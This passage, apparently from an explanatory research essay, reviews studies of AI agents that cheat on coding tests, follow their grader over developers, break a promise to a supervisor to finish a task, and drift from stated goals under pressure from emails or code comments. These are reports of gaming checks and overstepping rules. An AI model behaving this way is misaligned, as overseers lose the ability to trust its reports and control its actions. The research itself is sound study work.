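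Agents may still be mistaken about what the rules allow. Opus 4.1 justified one forbidden change as "backward compatibility", and Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had made up an excuse or misunderstood the task. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that when asked about their own attempted cheating, models described it as wrong less than half the time, possibly because some had misunderstood. But The Decoder reports that in one of these tests, GPT-5.6 Sol considered whether a planned action would break the rules, then took a different forbidden action.

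Ambiguity explains much more of the cheating. Stricter wording cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%, so most of its cheating on those problems can't reflect a fixed goal of passing. The drop from 54% to 9% when agents had the option to stop has a similar explanation, because without that option they had to keep working while the system told them their code had failed. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, also believes that prompts and exact task wording can influence cheating rates. But o3 cheated on a third of the short problems even under the strictest instructions.

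Vaid's experiments show that it can be hard to tell whether an agent cheats because its instructions are ambiguous or because it has a preference for passing. When the instructions included a sentence stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 trials. Without that sentence, agents in teams whose shared record of work was still empty cheated in only 4 of 68. The rule against cheating applied in both cases, and the sentence described only what the scorer would do. An agent would respond to the sentence if it cared about passing, or if it took the sentence as permission to cheat.

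Højmark and colleagues separate the two more cleanly by changing what a model believes about its scorer, which they call the grader:

1. They write thousands of documents about a world in which the grader prefers one thing and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
2. They train one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
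3. They give both copies the same tasks and compare what they do.

Let R(G_f, D_¬f) be how often a model does f when it believes that the grader wants f and the developer wants the opposite. The measure is then

R(G_f, D_¬f) − R(G_¬f, D_f).

A positive gap means that the model does what the grader rewards rather than what the other authority wants. The documents have to say that the two conflict, because a model that learned only what the grader rewards might infer that everyone else wants the same thing.

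The researchers applied this to four copies of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Some tests concerned style choices that a coding task leaves open, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 evaluations, later copies followed the grader's preferences more than earlier ones. There was little or no such trend when the conflict was between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. A tendency to follow the grader's preferences, whatever the task, fits the definition of a residual preference.

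This tendency could also lead the model to break an explicit promise. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but using it would let the model finish the task.

| Copy of o3 | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
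| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

This is the best evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to serve its scorer, because an unclear instruction or a lack of skill would affect both columns. But on two of the four main coding evaluations, the increase during training was small and uncertain. The method also sometimes misidentified the authority that researchers had deliberately trained a model to please, though it was mostly right. And OpenAI didn't release these copies of o3, so released models with safety training may behave differently.

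Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained the model gpt-oss-20b in coding environments where cheating earned reward. Its cheating rate on impossible LiveCodeBench tasks rose from 3% to 38%. Teaching the model written principles beforehand, including one against gaming evaluations, did not prevent the increase. The researchers suggest that training that rewards cheating may have contributed to recent incidents in which agents broke rules they knew.

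In that experiment the reward was wrong, so the result is goal misspecification, not goal misgeneralization. The o3 results could have either cause. A model could learn to optimise for its grader from flawed scorers that reward cheating, or from correct ones that never penalise it for doing so.

### How long agents keep a stated goal

Cues other than tests can also compete with an instruction. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied *goal drift*, an agent's tendency to depart from its stated goal over time. Their agents managed a simulated investment fund. The *system prompt*, the standing instructions at the start of a model's input, set their goal as either maximising profit or minimising the emissions of the companies they invested in. The agents then received emails and news stories containing arguments for the opposite goal, but no orders to switch.

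The drift score is the fall in the share of available money that the agent invests in line with its goal, compared with a run without pressure. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. When the prompt only stated the goal, four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was emissions. Telling the models to pursue only the stated goal and completely ignore the other almost eliminated the drift.

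Agents had more difficulty when they had to pursue the opposite goal temporarily and then switch back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always bought the right shares after the switch, even when the temporary phase had lasted 64 steps and filled more than 90,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but in the hardest condition it failed to sell a few of the old shares.

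Arike and colleagues then tested whether the agents drifted because the instruction was so far back in the text. In most cases, the agents drifted much less when filler of the same length replaced the temporary phase. When the researchers kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's replies with nonsense, drift increased with the number of nonsense replies. This suggests that the agents were copying their own earlier behaviour, like the imitators with the copycat problem, though most of the correlations supporting this explanation weren't statistically significant.

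*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found almost no drift in newer models under the original pressure. But when these models took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted, several kept drifting the same way. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the stated goal. Some of the remaining drift came from ambiguity, since GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the prompt made clear that the budget included shares the fund already held. How well a model obeyed the system prompt over a contradictory user message was a poor predictor of drift. In a simulated emergency room, most models recovered from the inherited drift.

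One of their experiments resembles the XLand test with a changed goal. Each model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt to low emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched reliably. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, much as π0 kept reaching for the first bowl. The version of Sonnet that reasons before acting usually switched. No message announced the change, so the models that didn't switch may not have detected it.

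The effect of a competing cue also depends on what it argues for. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a rule and 12 tasks in a row, with comments in the code arguing against the rule. When the rule told GPT-5 mini to skip certain security checks for speed, it went from never breaking the rule to breaking it every time by the ninth task. When the rule required the checks and the comments argued for speed, it drifted much less. A separate check of what the agent wrote found that it had planned these violations.

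GPT-5 mini therefore seems to have a preference for security that didn't come from its prompt. But some of the comments claimed to come from auditors or regulators, and a careful employee might also reconsider after reading them. The other two models rarely broke either rule in this pair, and one, Grok Code Fast 1, gave way to comments arguing against privacy in another pair.

### What pretraining changes

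The robot policy GR00T-N1.6 moved down when given the instruction "red" because it had learned the wrong meaning for the word. A language model that considers whether an action is forbidden and then takes another forbidden action has a different problem, because it understands the rule well enough to discuss it. This shows that an agent can understand an instruction and still not follow it. Game and robot experiments could hardly have shown this, because their agents learned what most instructions meant from the same training that taught them to act.

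The same difference limits the comparison. Language models learn what instructions mean mainly from text, so when Claude Opus 5.5 reports every faulty test, we can't credit its fidelity to training on varied goals. Their training text also covers tests and graders, which gives them much more opportunity than an XLand agent has to form an idea of a scorer that they could then try to satisfy. SIMA 2 is closer to the language-model agents in this respect because it uses Gemini both as its core and as its reward model.

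None of these studies varied the number of training tasks on its own. The later copies of o3 had more reinforcement learning than the earlier ones, but not necessarily more goals. A direct test would be to train copies of one pretrained model for equally long with the same kind of scorer, some on a hundred tasks and others on a hundred thousand, and then test them on ImpossibleBench. If Højmark and colleagues are right, the extra tasks alone would help little. The training would also need traps like those Cotra considers, such as tasks in which the visible tests are wrong and the agent earns reward for reporting them.
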